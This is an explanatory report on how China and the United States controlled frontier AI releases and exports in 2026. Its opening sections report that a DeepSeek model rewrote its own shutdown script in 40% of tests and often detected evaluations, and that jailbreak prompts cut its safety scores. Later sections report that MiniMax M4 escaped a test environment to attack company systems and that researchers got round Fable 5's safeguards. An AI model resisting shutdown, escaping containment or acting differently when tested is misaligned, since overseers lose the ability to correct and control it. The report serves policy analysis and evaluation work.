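Most foreign restrictions were about data, but the weights carry their own risks. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that does research and consulting on AI safety, tested one of DeepSeek's recent models for these risks in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests. Concordia says that its fee did not depend on the findings and that DeepSeek could not change them.

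In one group of tests, the model could edit the script meant to shut it down. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without additional safeguards, and in 12% with them. Running downloaded weights without adding any safeguards is much closer to the 40% case.

The 40% result doesn't show how often DeepSeek's model would resist being switched off in real use. Concordia warns that the model often detected the tests, particularly the benchmarks for shutdown resistance. It might have treated the script as a puzzle and be more obedient in real use, or it might have behaved better because it had detected the test. Concordia also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods.

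The results on misuse are more directly relevant to open release:

- **Cyberattacks.** The model can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology.** It beats human baselines on some tests and could help a user solve problems in laboratory work.
- **Deliberate attacks on its safeguards.** Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get round its refusals. Additional safeguards won back between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

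Concordia judged the model much safer than its April predecessor, with less dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. But a less capable model can still be riskier to release if its safeguards are weak.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

A week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", its term for dangers that could affect society on a large scale. The policy covers four risk areas:

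1. cyberattacks
2. chemical and biological risks
3. harmful manipulation, such as large-scale deception
4. loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves

According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will start approving the hosted service and the weights separately, so a model that is ready for the app may not be ready for download. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas without the filters it uses on its own servers.

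DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so, 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Its tests therefore cover what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

Each model gets a level in each risk area. DeepSeek compares it with the best open-weight model and the best closed models available through an API.

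| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the best closed models | Analyse how close the model is to DeepSeek's red lines, reduce the risks, consider a gradual release and get the ethics committee's approval |
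| L3 | At or above the best closed models | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines; the committee must also approve |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

The ethics committee supervises the policy and must approve any release of weights at L2 or L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons. They come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that test models independent of those that manage releases. The final decision still rests with DeepSeek employees, though, and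 the company may want to release the weights.

Outsiders will be able to check only part of this. DeepSeek will state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. But it relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits. It also hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model.

### One model through the levels

Scores make the procedure easier to follow, although DeepSeek doesn't use a single scale like this one. Imagine a new model with these dangerous abilities, each scored out of 100:

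| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 65 | 85 | 60 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |

The new model's average is 56, slightly below the best open-weight model's 57.5, so an overall ranking would not show the problem. DeepSeek sets the levels separately, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) emphasises, so the model's score of 70 for cyberattacks is enough to send the weights to the committee.

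DeepSeek could still offer the model through its app with separate approval. If the committee rejected the weights, foreign users would get a filtered service but couldn't download the model. If further training raised the cyber score to 82, the model would reach L3, and DeepSeek could publish it only with a documented safety margin.

If a competitor publishes an open-weight model with a cyber score of 75, the first version of DeepSeek's model, at 70, drops from L2 to L1 although it has not changed. There is a good argument for this, since a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a better one. But it also lets the least careful developer loosen the standard for everyone. DeepSeek could even loosen it for itself, because each L2 model it publishes may become the new standard for L1. The analysis against fixed red lines would limit this, but DeepSeek requires it only from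 L2 upwards.

In Concordia's results, for example, V4 Pro 0813 was below the best open-weight model in every area, so it would apparently count as L1 throughout, even though it rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases. The levels alone would not stop such a model, but DeepSeek's ordinary assessment might, because it also tests behaviour.

L3 may also rarely apply at first, because the leading Chinese systems still trail the best closed American models. But a model that is weaker overall can still be ahead in one dangerous area.

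### MiniMax M4

MiniMax, which also makes the companion app Xingye, released M4 in the same week. In its announcement, the company describes M4 as the leading Chinese and open-source model on most of the tasks it tested. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to both the announcement and TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

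*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) describes the restrictions in the state newspaper *Global Times*. MiniMax said it had limited some of M4's capabilities in the general version and would provide them separately to a few "compliant domestic research institutions". Ma also counts MiniMax among the companies delaying the release of their weights.

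According to MiniMax, M4 found and patched serious flaws in widely used open-source software without relying on existing reports. It also combined several flaws to escape from a closed test environment and attack the company's own systems, which MiniMax strengthened as a result. It also broke published encryption schemes that had not been publicly broken, as far as is known.

Two weeks earlier, MiniMax had published similar results on encryption from a research model it used only internally. The model attacked LOCKER, a candidate in a competition for new American encryption standards. It shrank a calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the secret in two seconds. In another candidate's official code, it found "&" where "&&" was needed and used the mistake to forge signatures. Many of the targets were old competition entries that never became standards, so the attacks are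 better evidence of the model's skill than of an immediate danger to online banking.

The word "domestic" suggests the restrictions may have reasons besides safety, since a laboratory in Singapore could handle a dangerous model as responsibly as a laboratory in Shanghai. By offering the full abilities only within China, MiniMax reduces misuse and also keeps valuable technology in the country, a separate concern of the Chinese authorities.

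If MiniMax only trained M4 to refuse certain requests, people with the weights could probably undo some of that with further training. Removing the model's ability to fulfill those requests, or keeping the weights private, would be more reliable.

### Frameworks without legal force

No Chinese law is known to require DeepSeek's levels or MiniMax's restrictions. The closest official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is only guidance and sets no capability level at which a developer should keep weights private.

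The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, deals more directly with dangerous abilities. Its first version, from July 2025, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks. A model below both lines can go into normal use with monitoring. A model between them needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or release. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0.

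| Document | Author | Binding? | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | CAC and six other agencies | Yes | No filing until someone uses them for a public service in mainland China |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Two bodies under the CAC | No | Developers should assess flaws that spread to later models |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | Red lines that a developer can choose to adopt |
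| DeepSeek's policy | DeepSeek | Only within the company | Extra conditions at L2 and L3 |

Concordia therefore helped to write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, and DeepSeek also paid it to test a model. This doesn't discredit Concordia's findings, several of which were unflattering, but they would be more convincing if a second evaluator that had no part in the framework confirmed them.

### Are the limits really voluntary?

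These promises are legally voluntary. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek calls its AI risk policy an internal framework, so the company could presumably rewrite it without asking a regulator. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

The timing suggests that they were also preparing for regulation. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a rule change might be imminent. Registration of some technology transfers began in October, and officials were reportedly drafting new safety standards in November. A company that already has levels and a committee will find new rules easier to meet. It may also influence them, as DeepSeek and MiniMax could when they helped draft the national standard for chatbots.

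DeepSeek could be preparing for European rules as much as Chinese ones. Its four risk areas closely match the four in the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, and it also uses the EU's term "systemic risk".

Officials may also have privately asked companies for restraint. *Global Times* quotes a Beijing professor, Liu Wei, who calls the limits "self-initiated" and denies that companies are abandoning open source. Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new safety restrictions. *Global Times* is a state newspaper, so its praise shows that the limits are politically welcome, but it doesn't show who first proposed them.

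If DeepSeek withheld a model's weights, commercial motives would be the hardest explanation to rule out. A model that reaches L3 would match the best closed models in at least one area and would probably also be the one DeepSeek could sell at the highest price, so keeping its weights private would serve both safety and sales. Removing a dangerous but profitable ability from the paid API as well would be stronger evidence of a safety motive, because DeepSeek would lose revenue.

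## What needs Beijing's permission before it leaves China?

Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) before they transfer certain AI technologies abroad. A draft published the same day would require a licence to export the technology behind the most capable models and ban a few exports altogether. Foreigners could still use Chinese chatbots, and developers could still publish their models' weights under an automatic licence. The draft would mainly affect companies that want to sell their technology or install private copies of it abroad.

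### How the export catalogue works

The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) controls technology exports through a catalogue it draws up with the science ministry. Technologies listed as prohibited may not leave China, and those listed as restricted need a licence. Companies may export everything else without a licence if they register the contract, as a ministry spokesperson explained in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

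Other laws, not the catalogue, explain how officials decide whether to grant a licence, according to CSET, which translated the July 2025 version. MOFCOM had just added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET took as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

The catalogue covered some AI well before October 2026. Since 2020, for example, it has restricted the kind of recommendation technology that TikTok uses.

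### Two measures in one announcement

The Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry jointly issued Announcement No. 48 (official text in 商务部, 2026). It contains a duty and a draft, and only the duty took effect immediately.

| | Registration | Draft catalogue entries |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 16 October 2026 | Open for comment until 15 November 2026 |
| Technologies | All 40 in the draft | 14 to prohibit, 26 to restrict |
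| What the exporter must do | Give MOFCOM details of the deal beforehand | Get a licence for restricted items; keep prohibited ones in China |
| End date | When the revised catalogue takes effect | None |

A company has to register in any of four situations:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. It licenses the technology for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller changes to someone outside China.
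4. MOFCOM specifically tells companies to register.

The form covers the exporter, the recipient and its country, the technology's purpose and the value of the deal. The duty also applies to unfinished deals signed before 16 October. MOFCOM's spokesperson (2026) said that exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The announcement doesn't mention approval, so registration seems to require only informing the government. But it gives officials early warning of a deal, which they could then stop with other powers, such as the security review of foreign investment. The spokesperson said the aim was to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks.

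As far as is publicly known, MOFCOM had not issued a final catalogue by early December 2026. Companies still had to register, but the new bans and licences did not yet apply. Read literally, the rules allowed a company to register and export a technology that the draft would prohibit, although few would want to attract that attention.

### The AI items

Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI and 17 concern solar power and biomedicine. The detailed thresholds are in an annex to the announcement. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article for the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, gives most of them. *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (华尔街见闻, 2026) gives the wording of the main prohibited items.

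| Technology | Draft treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | Any size |
| Models trained on "important data" | Restricted | Any size |
| Core technology of large models | Restricted | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| Agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | High performance |
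| Other agents | Restricted | High performance |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | – |
| AI that helps to find software flaws | Restricted | – |
| Chip design | Restricted | Advanced features, such as a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or below |
| Technology for computing clusters | Restricted | Clusters with 10,000 or more accelerator chips |

China's data security law classes "core data" and "important data" as its two most sensitive grades. Core data concerns matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. A chatbot trained on ordinary websites would probably contain neither, but a model trained on a state power company's records might.

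The draft defines high performance for agents in unusual detail. An agent's technology qualifies if it meets any one of three standards:

- **Planning.** It can divide a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the job and a 90% success rate on the steps.
- **Teamwork.** It can run at least 60 agents at once, with limits on how much slower or less consistent they may be.
- **Tools.** It can work with at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90% of the time and combine three or more with 90% success.

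The planning standard is less demanding than it sounds. If an agent succeeds at each of 20 steps 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all 20 without an error in only about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). 荣 expects that office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could qualify. Whether an agent qualifies would also depend on the tasks, because the same agent could succeed on 95% of easy steps and 60% of hard ones.

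A separate definition covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions, if they react within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units and beat 90% of human players in standard games. 荣 thinks this is aimed at military uses, but notes that it could also cover the decision software behind Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing AI. The companies could still sell the games abroad.

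The same distinction between a product and the technology behind it applies to chips. Huawei could export a finished AI chip but would need a licence to sell the design.

### A model with 2.8 trillion parameters

A model counts as core model technology if it meets any one of the three tests, and large Chinese models usually meet the parameter test more easily than the compute test.

Take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that it uses 60 billion of them for each token and that its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing work:

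training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The example therefore needs

6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

This is about a seventh of the compute threshold, although the model is well above the parameter threshold. The rule of thumb leaves out later stages, such as training by trial and error, but those would need about six times as much computing as the initial training for the model to reach 10^26.

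Other illustrative models with the same 40 trillion tokens give quite different results:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training operations | Size tests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | 60 billion | 1.4 × 10^25 | Parameters |
| 1.9 trillion | 60 billion | 1.4 × 10^25 | Neither |
| 500 billion | 500 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Compute |

The first two models cost about the same to train, but only the larger one is large enough to need a licence. This matters because many Chinese developers use mixture-of-experts designs, which have many parameters but need relatively little training compute. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. MiniMax's M4 would also exceed 2 trillion.

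A model with 1.9 trillion parameters would be below the size limit, but the top-ten test might still apply to it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 荣 puts it among the world's ten best models.

The top-ten test is also the vaguest of the three. 荣 doesn't name a leaderboard, and a model's rank often differs between mathematics, coding and conversation. An unchanged model could also stop meeting the test once enough competitors overtook it.

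### Which exports stay free

MOFCOM's spokesperson said that permission depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The draft leaves out APIs, apps, websites and online software services because users of a hosted service never receive the weights. It also leaves out small versions of models that run on a user's own device.

Technology that a company has already made public, through an open release or an academic paper, is also outside the controls. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models that are already open are exempt, while future open releases of restricted technology would need a licence but could get it automatically. The spokesperson said automatic licensing lets companies export almost as soon as they report.

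Suppose that the developer of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model has not yet released it and trained it on neither core nor important data. It could take the model abroad in several ways:

| What the developer does | Under the draft | Registration now? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells API access from China | Outside the controls | No |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | Unclear; may depend on whether a foreign subsidiary gets a licence to use the technology |
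| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Apparently yes |
| Installs a private copy at a German bank | Ordinary licence | Yes |
| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence | Yes |

The bank could avoid the wait by choosing a model whose weights are already public. It would have to wait for ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept the weights private. For a foreign customer that wants to run a model itself, the draft would make open Chinese models easier to get than closed ones.

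If a company takes a public model and improves it privately for the bank, the original is exempt but the improvements may not be. The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when exempting APIs, so it's also unclear whether a company may offer foreigners access to a model trained on core data.

Automatic licensing would also cover chip production at foreign factories, joint research abroad, work on international standards, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad for their own use. A company that sold a complete 10,000-chip computing centre to a customer in the Middle East would need an ordinary licence, according to 荣. MOFCOM also promises extra help with exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The controls would therefore be looser for some countries than for others, although the draft names no country as a target.

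### From closed talks to a public draft

The options that leaked in summer 2026 were harsher than the October draft. They ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. They were discussed in closed-door talks that Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates to June, the month Washington restricted some American models. MOFCOM led the talks, and the NDRC and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part.

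Chinese officials discussed limits on sending important training data abroad and on letting foreigners download model weights, according to two people involved in the talks, cited in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Under those limits, foreign customers would have kept their access to hosted services. But Reuters reported in July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a later Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, adds chip designs to the subjects discussed.

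| Subject | Reported in July | Draft of October |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of weights | Limits under discussion | Automatic licence for new open releases; existing ones exempt |
| Hosted access from abroad | Reports differ | Outside the controls |
| Sensitive training data | Limits on sending it abroad | Controls on models trained on it |
| Chip designs | Controls under discussion | Restricted if advanced |

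The companies objected, and the change on downloads suggests they had some success. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls, and notes that downloadable weights had helped Chinese models spread abroad. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a social media account linked to state television, quotes two lawyers who took part in the discussions. They said officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed, and the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. They now want clearer instructions on how to apply it.

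These lawyers were speaking to a state outlet that wanted to reassure companies, and the strictest options may never have had much support. Still, the outcome resembles that of the Interim Measures in 2023, when companies also won their main concessions before the rules became final.

### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week of the announcement. 玉渊谭天 reported on 22 October that both had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad, and IT之家 reported the same the next morning in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

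Registration can't have taken either company more than six days, since it wasn't required before 16 October. A chatbot filing takes far longer, so registration seems to have hardly delayed these two companies.

Neither report names the models or the foreign licensees, and a state-linked account had good reason to publicise two quick successes during a week of talk about a "Chinese AI ban". Figures on how many companies had tried to register and how long the slowest had waited would be more useful. An open release is also the easy case, and MOFCOM might ask many more questions about a sale of technology to an American company.

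### Manus

The Manus case shows that Beijing could block a sale of AI technology without the new catalogue entries, even after the company had moved abroad. Manus makes an AI agent that became famous in spring 2025, about a year before OpenClaw. 荣 gives most of the timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Manus's agent attracts wide attention |
| Summer 2025 | The company moves its headquarters and core staff to Singapore |
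| December 2025 | Meta announces that it will buy Manus for $2–2.5 billion |
| Less than two weeks later | Several Chinese agencies begin to investigate |
| April 2026 | The NDRC's office for foreign investment reviews prohibits the deal and orders the parties to withdraw from it |
| August 2026 | Manus says it has ended the arrangement and is independent again |

Meta wanted to build Manus's technology into its own products, including its AI assistant. Chinese officials looked at where the technology came from, even though the company Meta was buying was formally Singaporean. 荣 describes the Singapore company as a shell and quotes the Fudan Development Institute, a Shanghai think tank, which called the method "going abroad by taking a bath". The phrase suggests a company that washes off its Chinese origin before a sale.

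The clearest legal ground for the decision is the security review of foreign investment, because the office that runs this review issued it. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an online digest, says that the NDRC also cited the export catalogue and the rules on sending data abroad. It adds that the NDRC found that Manus had developed its core technology in China, handled huge amounts of user data and had not fully separated itself from two affiliated companies in Beijing. The digest is obscure, so the two additional grounds remain unconfirmed.

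If the digest is right, Manus might have strengthened its case by cutting its remaining ties with Beijing before the sale. But a complete separation would have meant moving Chinese technology to Singapore, which could have required an export licence.

Manus took about four months to announce that the deal was over. An order like this can return the shares and the name, but it can't erase anything Meta's engineers may have learned from Manus in the meantime. Beijing is better off hearing about a sale before it happens, as the October registration duty requires. The third situation on the duty's list, a transfer of control over the technology to someone outside China, closely fits the Manus deal.

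### What is left for other start-ups

The State Council, China's cabinet, also tightened control over companies that move abroad with its Provisions on Outbound Investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to 荣, the provisions control how companies move their people and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies matter.

Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* advises companies covered by the outbound security review to prepare before they invest. Penalties under the provisions are in addition to those in the laws on export control, data security and personal information, and authorities can refer serious cases for criminal prosecution.

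A founder who hopes to sell a start-up to an American company now has a strong reason to start it outside China, before it owns any Chinese technology. That would protect a future sale but deprive the start-up of Chinese subsidies, local engineers and perhaps its first customers. A founder who starts in China and moves later, as Manus did, risks losing the buyer after years of work. Foreign investors will probably pay less for such a company, because they may not be able to sell it to the highest bidder.

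There is little evidence yet of how many founders have changed their plans. The largest developers can still raise money without an American buyer. 荣 cites industry reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round grew to 100 billion yuan, that Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, and that Kling AI, a video generator, is preparing to raise at least $1 billion there. A start-up with 20 employees and one good product can't easily list in Hong Kong, so the loss of foreign buyers hurts it more.

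Foreign users could lose some products as a result. Meta would have brought Manus's agent to people who already use Meta's apps, and Manus now has to reach them on its own. The agent still exists, though, and an independent Manus may compete harder than it would have as part of Meta.

### Security, bargaining or keeping technology?

MOFCOM says it controls AI mainly to prevent misuse. Its spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack power grids or government systems, and said restrictions help keep AI under human control. The proposed ban on such technology fits this reason well.

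The draft requires only an automatic licence to release a restricted model's weights to the whole world, but an ordinary licence to install the model at one bank. This fits badly with the idea that officials care most about misuse, because they would then be strictest about publishing weights, which nobody can recall. The ban on malicious code might also apply to a general model that is very good at hacking, which would make the draft more consistent, but nothing in the published summaries confirms this.

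玉渊谭天 argues that this openness helps security. Testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, so publishing the weights lets many more researchers look for problems. But from the same day, attackers can also study the model and remove its safeguards.

Bargaining with Washington is a plausible second motive. 荣 describes the list as leverage in international talks on AI, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) presents it as China's answer to American chip controls. MOFCOM denies aiming at any country, but Zhong Lun reports that in January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses.

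Beijing may also see an opportunity to bargain with Washington. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes Washington as choosing between strict enforcement of its chip controls and a more transactional approach to China. If Beijing expects an offer, it has reason to prepare something to give up in return.

However, the AI entries would give Beijing little to bargain with. American companies can already download many of the best Chinese models for free, and the draft would still allow this. American companies will sometimes pay billions for Chinese AI technology, as the Manus case shows, but Washington is unlikely to relax its chip controls so that Meta can buy a start-up. Controls on solar or battery technology, where China leads, seem more useful for bargaining.

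The wish to keep valuable technology in China explains more of the draft. Chip designs and cluster software pose little direct danger in a terrorist's hands but would help a foreign competitor. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who say that China once mainly imported technology but now also exports it, and needs to stop core technologies from leaving. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also lists protecting core technologies as an aim, alongside national security.

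This motive conflicts with the push for open models, which gives technology away. Officials probably accept the conflict because they value the foreign users and influence that open models bring, and because companies lobbied to keep publishing them. The draft limits what a company can do with the training data and methods it keeps private, but contains little about the engineers who know them. If officials in Zhejiang did collect the passports of DeepSeek's staff, they seem to have noticed this gap early.

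## How does the United States hold back an AI release?

No US law requires a company to get federal approval before launching an AI model. But in June 2026 the government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for about two to three weeks each, although it had not yet settled on criteria for doing so. Most other American controls apply after launch, when users, state officials or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) take action against a company.

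| | June executive order | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | From 2 June | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |
| Form | Voluntary review | Binding licence requirement | Request |
| Legal basis | The president's authority over federal agencies | Export-control law | None made public |
| What the government wanted | Access to the model, to test its cyber capabilities | A fix for a reported weakness, and closer cooperation | More testing and answers from OpenAI's experts |
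| Delay | Up to 30 days | 18 days | 13 days |
| What the company could contest | Little, since the order creates no enforceable rights | Whether online access is an export, with limited court review | No formal order to challenge |

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

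A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

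### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

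The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company later reported that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

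The government's supporters described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who linked the bypass to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the weakness down, but the government released little that outsiders could use to check either account.

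Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about weaknesses and computing power for joint research. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

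The suspension changed the product as well as interrupting it, because the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### Was online access an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad.

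Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak in at least two ways. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but barred foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model online counts as an export, because the user receives an answer, not the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. China's commerce ministry left online access out of its draft export controls for much the same reason.

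Commerce could reply that a foreign competitor can copy much of a model through distillation, without having the weights. Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible, partly because some answers could be controlled technical information. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote access.

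Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once foreign users regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, so the suit did not settle whether the order was legal.

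### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned against a public release without approval.

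The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the preview as a short-term step and objects to making such a process the default because it keeps good tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

The public launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Regulation delayed it by at most those 13 days, and perhaps by less, since OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities as a reason for a phased release.

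In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official says that no government permission "is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. That may be correct in law, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because Commerce had just forced a competitor's models off the market. By agreeing to a request, OpenAI was also left with no formal decision to challenge in court.

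### A framework that only a few companies have seen

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and does not plan to publish it. Officials showed it to a few large developers but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even those developers have to rely partly on memory.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the review, a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. China's filing system does not cover a developer's internal use of its models.

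Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. This will make the tests more realistic, but it will leave companies with less work to do during the 30 days, so more of that time will delay the release.

OpenAI's next model, Astra, had been through the review by early September. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman stresses that the review was voluntary but says OpenAI "of course did it," and he calls it productive.

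Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. An open-weight developer would then escape the review but could lose sales because its model lacked that apparent approval.

### Controls after launch

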